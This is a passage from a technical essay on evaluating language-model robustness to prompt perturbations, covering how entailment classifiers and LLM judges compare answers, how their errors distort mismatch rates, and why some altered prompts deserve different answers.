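Because "white" doesn't entail "not white", the rule should catch the negations that embeddings miss. But it can also separate two correct answers when one gives more detail. "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" entails that Darwin wrote the book, but the bare name doesn't entail the date. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested this on 1,000 factual questions, pairing the shortest and longest correct answers out of 20 samples for each question. The classifier's average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.291. These pairs are the hardest for the rule because they differ most in length, but altered prompts may well change the length of an answer too.

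A common remedy is to extract a short answer first and compare only that. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) adopted it after a test that asked a model for the capital of Australia several times. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics, and the entailment rule put them in different groups, as if the model were almost completely unsure of the capital. The extra details were false, so the rule was right to treat the full texts as different. Extracting "Canberra" is enough for a tester who only cares about the capital, but it hides the invented details from one who cares about the whole answer.

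*Robustness in Large Language Models* describes the DefAn benchmark, which also compares claims instead of full texts. DefAn gives a model up to about 15 paraphrases of a prompt and reports how often the most common factual claim appears, so no single answer has to be the reference.

The classifier also needs input in a suitable format. "Darwin" is hard to interpret without the question, but when the researchers in the Canberra example put each answer into a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template, the classifier's entailment probabilities fell even for nearly identical answers. They concluded that the template was too unlike the classifier's training texts.

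Even a perfect entailment classifier can wrongly merge two answers. If the request is to put "Brutus killed Caesar" into the passive voice, "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar was killed by Brutus" entail each other, but only the second follows the request. Actual classifiers also make mistakes. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which uses agreement between answers to detect wrong ones, reports an audit of 200 pairs merged by a small entailment classifier, in which 8 per cent of the merges were clearly wrong. On two sets of factual questions, replacing exact match, which doesn't allow for paraphrases, with this classifier made every agreement-based method 1.1 to 2.6 points worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

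### A language model as judge

A judge model receives the question, both answers and an instruction to decide whether the answers match. Hua and colleagues, for example, instruct the judge to ignore any explanation, not to answer the question, and to return "true" or "false" with a reason. No formula determines the verdict, so different judges can disagree about the same pair of answers.

The wording of the judge's instruction also matters. *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes a consistency score in which the judge decides whether two answers contradict or support each other. A judge that looks only for contradictions could match "Spain" with "Italy" as countries that border France, and a short answer about Darwin with a long one, because neither pair is contradictory. But it could also match a correct answer with an irrelevant one, because those don't contradict each other either.

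#### Strict and lenient judges

The usual way to check a judge is to have people grade the same answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers and agreed with human graders 88.3 per cent of the time. It wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the correct answers (10.8 per cent of all answers) and wrongly accepted 3 per cent of the incorrect ones (0.9 per cent of all answers). For instance, it might reject an answer that was consistent with the official one but less detailed.

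Other judges err in the opposite direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of models' memory for users, had a linguist sort the errors of two judges. The Russian judge, POLLUX, was too strict about missing or unsupported details. DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient and marked 21 wrong answers as correct.

A model acting as judge can still mistake a new wording for a new answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared two judges, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4 per cent on average, but the smaller one more often rejected rewordings that were not obvious. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers and found that paraphrasing hardly affected a model's grading, while replacing words with synonyms reduced its reliability more than any other alteration. Some of those synonyms changed the meaning or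 broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to reject some of the altered answers.

Of the harmless variations in Nguyen and colleagues' riddles, judges had most difficulty with valid answers that differed from the reference. The two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with native speakers about as well as native speakers agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.8 in both cases). But each judge rejected 25 to 29 per cent of the answers that people had labelled valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5 per cent of those labelled simply correct. This fits the distinction between equivalence and acceptability, because recognising another valid answer takes local knowledge that the reference doesn't supply.

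One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The reference answer is "Schicksalstag" (day of fate), a name for 9 November. Native speakers accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" (the Germans' day of fate) but rejected "9. November" because it is the date, not the name. A judge that compared only the day each answer refers to would wrongly treat "9. November" as the same answer as the reference. If it required the exact name instead, it would wrongly treat "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" as a different answer.

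Using two judges helps less than one might expect, because they shared about two thirds of their errors. They also tended to be lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9 per cent of those from GPT-5.5. Disagreement between the judges was more useful. When they disagreed about an answer, two native speakers also disagreed about whether it was correct 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent when the judges agreed. A tester can therefore send the disputed answers to people, although some have no single right verdict.

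#### Judging two answers without a label

All these judges worked with a reference answer written by people. In a robustness test without labels, both answers come from a model, and either may be long, vague or wrong. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) is closer to this case. Its judges read five model responses, grouped them by meaning and turned the grouping into a confidence score. On 100 such lists, the judge gave the same score as two experts 66 per cent of the time and was within one point 91 per cent of the time. That may be enough to compare averages, but about a third of the individual scores differed from the experts'.

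Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, ran a user study with a sample of 2,976 and found that existing automatic measures of consistency typically don't match people's perceptions very well. They recommend using human judgements more widely.

### How comparator errors change the mismatch rate

Let m be the true share of pairs with different answers, a the share of equivalent pairs that the comparator wrongly separates, and b the share of different pairs that it wrongly merges. The tester then observes

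observed mismatch rate = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a

Suppose the judge has the same error rates as the one in *Beyond Case Law*: it marks 15 per cent of unchanged answers as changed (a) and misses 3 per cent of real changes (b). If 5 per cent of the answers really changed, the observed mismatch rate is 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19 per cent. About three quarters of those mismatches are the judge's errors.

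If the tester knows a and b, solving for m gives the true rate:

m = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here the estimate is (0.191 − 0.15) / 0.82 = 0.05, which matches the true rate. But if the tester takes a to be 12 per cent instead of 15, the estimate rises to 8.4 per cent. For a stable model, a small error in the estimate of a can therefore matter more than the effect under study. The tester also has to measure a and b on pairs like those in the test, because a judge's error rates on legal questions are a poor guide to its error rates on, for example, travel advice.

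You can't tell from the observed rate alone how much of it is error. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) notes that if a measure changes for nearly every altered input, either the system is very fragile or the measure is too superficial, such as a count of the characters in the output.

If a comparator wrongly separates equivalent answers, it exaggerates the model's fragility, but the mismatch rate remains an upper limit on the change in accuracy, though a looser one. If it wrongly merges different answers, the change in accuracy can exceed the mismatch rate. A tester who wants an upper limit on the harm should therefore use a strict comparator, while a tester who wants to show that a model is fragile needs a comparator that rarely separates equivalent answers.

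### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring errors. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, then scored the results with rigid methods where these were available and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 under the judge, so the models' ranking depended much less on the template.

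Both methods compare the models' answers with labels, so wrong clean answers can't affect the results, and the difference between 0.28 and 0.005 comes entirely from the scoring. That difference isn't only a matter of recognising new wordings, because the two methods score different outputs for multiple-choice questions. The rigid method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, while the judge reads the model's written reply.

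The open-ended benchmarks give a cleaner comparison. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, replacing word overlap with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, according to the paper's table. On MATH, the rigid method uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, and the correlation was 0.96 with either this method or the judge. So a program can reliably recognise new wordings where the rules of equivalence are known, as in algebra.

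#### Steady averages, changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to prompt templates than people had believed. They also had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On average, only 73 per cent of the questions kept the same grade, right or wrong, across all the templates.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same grade under all 12 templates |
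|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

The researchers present these figures as evidence that the templates have minimal impact. But while Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, its answers to 7 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA, its answers to 24 of the 50 questions changed in this way. People graded these answers, so a rigid comparator can't explain the changes. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, as with harmful changes and repairs.

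The table also makes the changes look more frequent than a test with one altered prompt would, because a single odd answer among 12 is enough to spoil a question's record. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of agreement among the 12 templates, from which one can work out how often two templates disagree. If p is the share of all graded answers that are correct, the average disagreement between two templates is

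(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p) ≤ (1 − κ) / 2

On GPQA, κ is 0.67, so switching between two templates changes the grade on at most about 16 per cent of questions on average. For all six benchmarks together, κ is 0.81 and the upper limit is about 9 per cent. Some of these changes could be run-to-run noise, since the study has no same-prompt control. The rates are much lower than rigid scoring would suggest, but they still matter to someone who relies on individual answers.

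#### Giving each answer several wordings

The wording of a label can also favour one model over another. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* examines multiple-choice tests that take the option with the most probable text as the model's answer. A model may have learned that a streak test identifies a mineral but assign a low probability to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" only because the wording is unusual.

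To separate wording from knowledge, the researchers trained English and Spanish models of three sizes on the same documents, using a machine translation for the Spanish. They also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. Their remedy, ParaEval, has another language model write about five paraphrases of every option and scores each option by its most probable version:

score of option i = max over wordings j of log P(wording j | question)

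The wrong options also need paraphrases. Rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy by at least 5 points, while rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12 points on one benchmark.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the English models led the Spanish ones by 2.7 to 3.8 points under standard scoring and by 0.4 to 0.5 points with ParaEval. On ARC-Easy, the gap between the two English models fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces the false gap to below one point, but it did not do so on every test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, a 4.4-point lead for one English model became a 1.3-point lead for the other. On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, gaps of 2.2 to 6.6 points remained after the researchers added more accepted wordings. Averaging the verdicts of three judge models brought these gaps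 below 2 points, so the list of accepted wordings was probably still incomplete.

ParaEval deliberately removes much of the variation that a robustness test is meant to measure. It takes the maximum over the wordings, which measures whether a model recognises the right answer in at least one of them. The researchers point out that an average would instead measure robustness to phrasing. Two models can therefore score almost equally under ParaEval even if one changes its answer whenever the wording changes.

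## What if the altered prompt deserves a different answer?

An alteration meant to leave the task unchanged can change it by accident. A correct answer to the clean prompt is then wrong for the perturbed one, so even an error-free comparator compares the perturbed answer with the wrong reference. The table gives five invented examples.

| Alteration | Clean prompt and correct answer | Perturbed prompt and correct answer |
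|---|---|---|
| A typo swaps two letters | What is a causal relationship? *One thing brings about another.* | What is a casual relationship? *A romance without commitment.* |
| A synonym changes a legal term | Does theft require force or threats? *No.* | Does robbery require force or threats? *Yes.* |
| A synonym changes a medical term | Is someone having a heart attack usually conscious? *Yes.* | Is someone having a cardiac arrest usually conscious? *No.* |
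| A paraphrase drops a condition | Can I take ibuprofen for a headache in the last three months of pregnancy? *Not unless a doctor advises it.* | Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? *Most adults can.* |
| A new format asks for more | Which planets are smaller than Earth? *Mercury, Venus and Mars.* | Put the planets smaller than Earth in a table with their diameters. *The same three planets, with diameters.* |

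A model that accounts for the change gives the answer in the last column. The comparator correctly reports a mismatch with the clean answer, and the tester records a failure. A model that ignores the change and repeats its clean answer gets full credit. In the last row, a lenient comparator might match the two answers because they name the same planets, but then a model that left out the diameters would pass too.

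*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of logical reasoning, describes a case in which a model was right to change its answer. Given the premise "My car has four wheels", the model accepted the conclusion "I own a car". When the premise mentioned a vehicle instead of a car, it answered "unknown", which is correct because a four-wheeled vehicle could be a quad bike.

### How the score errs in both directions

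Let v be the share of alterations that change the correct answer. Let g be the share of those cases in which the model changes its answer, and f the share of all other cases in which it does. Then

mismatch rate = (1 − v)f + vg

A good model has a low f and a high g, but a high g raises the mismatch rate. Suppose that v is 10 per cent and a tester compares two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
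| Answer changes when it shouldn't (f) | 4% | 8% |
| Answer changes when it should (g) | 90% | 20% |
| Mismatch rate | 12.6% | 9.2% |

B looks more stable, although it changes its answer twice as often when it shouldn't and fails to change it in four fifths of the cases where it should. A model that answered everything correctly would also score worse than B, with a mismatch rate of 10 per cent.

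The rule that accuracy can't change by more than the mismatch rate also fails when a perturbation changes the task. Suppose B answers every clean prompt correctly and each prompt has only one correct answer. On the perturbed prompts, B is wrong in the 7.2 per cent of cases where it changes an answer that was still correct, and in the 8 per cent where it keeps an answer that is no longer correct. Its accuracy falls by 15.2 points, but its mismatch rate is 9.2 per cent.

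Repeated runs don't reveal whether a perturbation has changed the correct answer, and neither do labels if the tester copies them from the clean prompt.

### How often alterations change the task

Unsuitable changes to the input caused the most false alarms in the metamorphic tests by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni. Older research on deliberate attacks gives more direct evidence, because several studies asked people to read the altered texts. Many of these attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its prediction.

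*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. In one sentence of a film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which seems reasonable.

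*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that four widely used substitution methods produce many substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that methods using WordNet, a dictionary database, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence. For example, they could replace "ride" with "motorbike" even when "ride" doesn't mean a vehicle.

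Rewording a prompt can change the correct answer even if the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task that asks whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label. Other edits change the meaning but not the correct answer, so reviewers in a robustness test need to consider the task as well as the two wordings.

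*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures how altering a text affects the correct answer. In a survey of 378 adults, participants gave the dataset's label, positive or negative, to 89 per cent of unaltered texts and 72 per cent of altered ones. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the alterations' effect than the 28 per cent of altered texts that didn't receive the dataset's label, because participants also disagreed with some of the original labels. The difference from unaltered texts was significant for five of the nine attacks.

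#### The 90 per cent figure from Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a robustness benchmark built by applying 14 kinds of attack to existing language tests, reports a much higher figure. Its abstract states that around 90 per cent of the attack examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the paper's own breakdown does not support this. The table averages the paper's figures for five attacks that alter individual words, across five tasks.

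| What happened to the example | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed by program: it fooled one model but not the others | 55% |
| Removed by program: it changed more than 15 per cent of the words | 26% |
| Removed after review: fewer than four of five people agreed on a label | 8% |
| Removed after review: people agreed on a different label | 5% |
| Kept | 7% |

More than half of the altered examples failed a test unrelated to meaning. Annotators read only about a fifth of all the altered examples. Of those they read, they agreed on a different label for 23 per cent and couldn't agree on any label for another 40 per cent. Some of this would have happened without an attack, since the annotators' majority vote also differed from the dataset's label on 5 to 15 per cent of unaltered examples, depending on the task.

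How often people agreed on a different label depended heavily on the kind of alteration. For TextBugger, which introduces typos, they did so on about 9 per cent of the examples they read. For the other four attacks, which mainly substitute words, the share was 22 to 29 per cent.

Human review missed some cases where the attack changed the correct answer. One task in the benchmark is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, the original questions ask about learning mixed martial arts at 26 and at 24, so they aren't equivalent. The attack changed the 26 to 24, so both questions now ask about the same age, but the label is still "not equivalent". All three models used to build the benchmark answered "equivalent", which the benchmark counts as an error.

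#### Why failures contain more bad alterations

An attack searches for alterations that change a model's prediction. A good model's prediction changes when the correct answer does, so the attack will tend to find alterations that change the correct answer. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports human judgements that fit this explanation. Replacing a word with a synonym changed the sentiment that people saw in 15 per cent of ordinary examples, but in 29 per cent of examples constructed so that the replacement would change a model's prediction.

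Rates from research on attacks are thus probably too high for random typos or for paraphrases written by a modern language model. People approved 92 to 98 per cent of the filtered paraphrases in the study by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues. But the same selection occurs when a tester looks only at the mismatches from an ordinary robustness test. In the invented example, only 10 per cent of the alterations change the task, yet they cause 71 per cent of Model A's mismatches (9 of 12.6 points).

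### Tests that expect the answer to change

A model that gives every prompt the same answer has a mismatch rate of zero, so a test of stability alone can't distinguish it from a model that answers every question correctly. The tester also needs alterations that deliberately change the correct answer, where a model fails if it repeats its answer to the clean prompt.

#### Classifiers that ignore too much

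*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that training for stability can make a classifier keep a prediction that was right for the original input after a small alteration changes the correct label. The paper calls this an *invariance* example. It uses *sensitivity* example for the case where a small alteration changes a correct prediction although the correct label stays the same. A mismatch rate can detect only sensitivity examples.

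The researchers worked with images of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. They tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to predict the original label for 87 per cent of the test images, however an attacker altered them, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 images within that limit so that people would see a different digit.

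When Tramèr and colleagues altered the images by hand, people saw a different digit in 88 per cent of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12 per cent. When a program made the alterations, people saw a different digit in 37 per cent, and the classifier agreed with them on 60 per cent. The guarantee held, so the classifier kept its original answer even when the alteration had made that answer wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also found that models that were more robust by the usual measure disagreed with people more often on such images.

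#### Changed numbers in fact-checking

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, apply the idea to language models that judge whether a claim is true, given evidence. They edit the numbers in real claims from fact-checking sites and check the results by hand. Some edits keep a true claim true, such as replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent". Others make the claim false, such as replacing "25 percent" with "between 30 and 40 percent".

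The table shows how five of the models handled 213 true claims when the edit wrote a number in words. One version of the edit kept the number the same ("12" became "twelve"), and the other changed it ("12" became "fifteen"). The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Same number: answers "true" | Different number: answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 68.5% |
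| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 86.4% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite order. A tester who used only the edits that keep the claim true would rank GPT-4o mini first and GPT-5 last. But a model that always answered "true" would score 100 per cent on those edits and 0 on the edits that make the claim false. GPT-4o mini accepted more than two fifths of the false claims, so part of its apparent stability is a tendency to answer "true".

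GPT-5 was right on both versions of a claim more often than GPT-4o mini was. GPT-5's error rates on the two versions add up to 36.6 per cent, so it was right on both for at least 63.4 per cent of the claims. GPT-4o mini was right on both for at most 56.8 per cent.

Making a model more alert to changes can also make it reject true claims. Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 58.8 to 88.2 per cent on claims with a minus sign added to a percentage, but fell from 71.5 to 63.1 per cent on unaltered true claims.

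Edits meant to change the answer can be invalid too. In one test, Aarnes and Setty replace the digits of a number with "#" symbols and set the correct answer to "false". Without examples in the prompt, no model got more than 26 per cent right, often because the models treated the symbols as a placeholder and answered "true". But hiding a number doesn't make a claim false. "Cannot tell" would be a better label, so these low scores are weak evidence that the models are fragile.

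#### Changed hazards and places

The correct answer can be longer than a single word. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for evaluating advice on natural hazards. It is unrelated to the SCORE benchmark that repeats each prompt five times. The framework contains 1,412 questions, such as how a heatwave or hurricane would affect the infrastructure of a particular US county. The researchers paraphrase each question, which should leave the advice much the same, and separately change the hazard, the place or both, which should change the advice.

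GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had average consistency scores of 0.86 to 0.89 when prompts were paraphrased. Changing the hazard or place lowered consistency for both models, as it should, but less for Gemini. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini's answers were more generic and so remained broadly applicable. Generic answers would have an advantage in a test that included only paraphrases.

This test has no labels for the new questions, so it can show only that the advice changed. A model that answered a question about wildfire in San Diego with advice about ice storms would score well on it. NumPert avoids this weakness because each edit determines the new correct answer.

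### How to check the alterations

The simplest check is for people to review a random sample of the perturbed prompts. Morris and colleagues recommend asking reviewers explicitly whether the changes preserve the meaning, since people may call two sentences with different meanings "similar" just because they differ by only a few words. In a robustness test, reviewers can also judge whether a correct answer to the clean prompt would still be correct for the perturbed one.

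The sample should include matches as well as mismatches, because a model that ignores a change in the task produces a match. It should also be fairly large. If reviewers find no invalid alterations in a random sample of 100, the true share could still be about 3 per cent, which matters for a model with a mismatch rate of 5 per cent.

Automatic filters can reduce the number of bad alterations. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because stricter rules also leave an attack with fewer options. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect similarity measure is as hard as solving the original task. If a measure always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different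 labels, it could be used to label any new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

A more thorough check is to have reviewers label each perturbed prompt by whether its correct answer has changed. They don't have to write out the answer, but they may need expert knowledge to judge it. Someone who doesn't know that theft and robbery are different crimes would wrongly conclude that the answer to the legal example in the table hasn't changed. The tester can then report f and g separately instead of adding them together, and can leave out prompts on which the reviewers disagree.

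#### Generating alterations from logic

Zhou and colleagues avoid most accidental changes of meaning by altering a formula instead of a sentence. Their tool starts with logic problems that have both a text and a formal version. It applies a law of logic to the formula, and a language model translates the result back into ordinary language. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two formulas are equivalent by that law, so only the translation can change the meaning.

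The researchers applied 20 such relations to six models, using 3,091 pairs of problems. The models changed their answers in 21 to 29 per cent of the pairs, for a total of 4,613 violations. To estimate how many were false reports, they took a random sample of 360 violations and had GPT-5.4 check whether each altered text matched its formula. It flagged 54, and human reviewers found four cases of *semantic drift* among them, where the translation had changed the meaning. The audit also found one *parsing error*, where the software had misread the model's answer. These five false reports made up about 1.4 per cent of the sample.

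This is far below the 38 per cent that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni found for ordinary text alterations, but people inspected every case in their sample. The LGMT audit would not count any drift that GPT-5.4 missed in the other 306 cases. The audit also checked whether the text matched the formula, not whether people would give the same answer. Some of the altered problems are odd. For example, one relation can add "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion, which makes no logical difference but could leave a reader unsure what the question means.

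All 20 relations require the answer to stay the same, so a model that always answered "unknown" would pass every test. Fewer violations don't necessarily mean better reasoning. When DeepSeek Reasoner was prompted to reason step by step, its violation rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent, but its accuracy on the original problems rose from 62 to 72 per cent, and the share of pairs in which it repeated a wrong answer fell from 29 to 14 per cent.

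Testers could also use formulas to build tests in which the answer should change. Negating the conclusion should swap "true" and "false" and leave "unknown" the same. A model that always answered "true" would fail such a test, but one that always answered "unknown" would still pass. To catch that model, the tester would need some problems whose correct answer is known to be "true" or "false".

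## When is agreement with the clean answer the right thing to measure?

Agreement with the clean answer is the right thing to measure when a tester wants to know whether a model treats two wordings of a request alike, because that requires comparing the two answers. A tester who wants to know whether the model is right needs a better reference than the model's own answer.

### Stability as the goal

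Suppose two patients with the same symptoms write to a medical chatbot, and one of them makes spelling mistakes. The chatbot advises the careful speller to see a doctor and the other to wait a week. A clinician might accept either answer, so both would count as correct and accuracy would not drop. The second patient still has a reason to complain, because spelling has nothing to do with the illness. Comparing the two answers would catch this fault, which scoring against labels would miss.

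Some variation that would be harmless elsewhere is therefore part of what the tester wants to measure. The comparator should still ignore differences in phrasing, but it should treat "see a doctor" and "wait a week" as different advice even if both are acceptable. The clean answer is used here as what the other patient heard, not as the truth, so swapping the two answers would not change the result.

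If the chatbot sometimes gives different advice in reply to identical messages, patients get unequal treatment regardless of their spelling, and the raw mismatch rate measures how often this happens. To find out whether poor spellers fare worse, the tester needs to know how far the mismatch rate exceeds the noise floor and in which direction the advice changes.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, argue for stability from a software developer's point of view. Some programs now call a language model as if it were an ordinary function, and a library builds the prompt from names and descriptions in the code. In one example, adding a grammatical article to a category's description changes how GPT-3.5 classifies a question. A programmer who makes such an edit doesn't expect the output to change and may never trace the fault. If the program chains several model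 calls, each change can also alter the next prompt. The paper concludes that an accurate but sensitive model might be a poor choice for production.

Developers of older classifiers had a similar concern. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) mention research that aims to make predictions reproducible and easier to debug by reducing *churn*, the disagreement between separately trained versions of a model. When a team replaces a model, the old model's output is a sensible reference even where it is wrong, because other parts of the system may depend on it.

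Stability is only one requirement, though. A chatbot that tells every patient to see a doctor gives consistent answers without helping any of them.

### A medical study with both references

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) compared models' medical advice with both the clean answers and clinicians' labels. They used 61 invented cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways that should not affect the advice. The alterations changed the spelling, spacing or capitals, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, which are all old models now.

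Another model reduced each reply to three yes/no answers: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they should receive a resource such as a lab test. The researchers then measured how often an answer changed, how often it changed towards less care, and how often it changed towards less care even though the clinician had advised more. They subtracted from each rate the corresponding rate they found when they sampled the clean prompt again. The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points.

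| Alteration | Any change | Change towards less care | Less care against the clinician's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos and lower case look about equally disruptive in the first column, but lower case caused far more of the errors in the last column. The last column can exceed the middle one, probably because it covers only cases with a clinician's label (80 per cent of the cancer cases and 60 per cent of the Reddit posts). The tone changes are the least clean test because a message that begins "Oh god" may reasonably suggest a more worried patient, whereas a doctor learns nothing from capitals and spaces.

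The mismatch rate can also understate a shift in one direction. For the question about visiting a clinic, converting the text to lower case raised the overall rate of changes by 1.3 points, but the rate of changes towards less care by 3.9. If both rates cover the same cases, changes towards more care must have become less common than in the repeated runs, which partly offset the increase in the total. On this question, Gourabathina and colleagues also found that under most alterations, advice to women changed more often than advice to men and was more often wrongly shifted towards less care.

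Overall accuracy on these questions, measured against the labels, did not change. Errors towards too little care increased, so other errors must have become rarer. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked medical students and a similar set of models the same three questions, and the models recommended managing at home far less often than the students. A plausible explanation is that the models were too cautious to begin with, so a general shift towards less care corrected some answers and made others dangerous. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, although wrongly telling a patient to stay at home may do more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

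On 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, however, seven of the alterations lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about 7 percentage points on average, whether the models read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. The researchers needed labels to establish that the same kinds of alteration reduced accuracy on this task but left it unchanged on the other.

### Agreement as a predictor of lost quality

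Another argument for the method is that agreement may track quality closely enough to replace labels. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by computing two scores for the same translations. The first needs a human translation as its label:

robustness = quality of the perturbed translation / quality of the clean translation

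Quality here means BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with the human one. The second score needs no human translation:

consistency = harmonic mean of BLEU(perturbed, clean) and BLEU(clean, perturbed)

BLEU, like word error rate, depends on which text is the reference, so Niu and colleagues compute it in both directions. The formula then treats the clean translation the same way as the translation it is compared with.

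In one of the researchers' examples, a single wrong letter in a Finnish sentence changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably". For the main test, they trained models for eight translation directions between English and German, French, Finnish or Japanese. The models used three different methods of splitting words into pieces, two of which varied the split during training to help the model handle odd spellings. The researchers misspelled 5 to 20 per cent of the words or changed the capitals in 30 to 90 per cent of the sentences. Within each language pair, robustness and consistency correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, and the two measures nearly always gave the same ranking of the models.

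The correlation is high partly because adding more misspellings lowers both scores, so they would move together even if consistency were poor at distinguishing models. The similar rankings are better evidence, but they cover only three closely related models in each direction.

The same consistency score can also mean different levels of robustness in different languages. With misspelled input, the standard English-to-German model had a robustness of 74 per cent and a consistency of 61 per cent. The English-to-Japanese model was more robust, at 82 per cent, but less consistent, at 55 per cent. Niu and colleagues describe consistency as sufficient but not necessary for robustness, because a sentence can be translated well in many ways.

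Even a perfect correlation would reflect only how much quality a model loses, not how good its translations are. In the paper's invented example, one model's BLEU falls from 40 to 38 on noisy text, while another's stays at 37. The second is more robust by the paper's formula, but the first translates the noisy text better. A model that gives the same bad translation for the clean and noisy text has a robustness of 1.

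Consistency probably worked well in this setting because misspellings rarely improve a translation, so most changes were for the worse. Language models' answers don't always get worse when they change. Stability and accuracy went together in the multiple-choice tests by Ok, Park and Lee, but in the experiments by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, meaningless text made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers less stable but more accurate.

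### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that disagreement can equal the error rate. They trained the same image classifier twice on the same labelled pictures, changing only a random element such as the starting weights or the order of the pictures. They then counted, without needing labels, how often the two versions disagreed on new pictures.

If both versions have an error rate of ε, their disagreement could range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never go wrong on the same picture. In practice it was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classifiers trained from different starting weights had an average error of 33.7 per cent and disagreed on 30.7 per cent of pictures.

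#### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the classifiers are collectively *calibrated*. Let qₖ(x) be the share of all possible training runs that would assign picture x to class k. The condition is

P(true class is k | qₖ(x) = q) = q, for every class k and every share q

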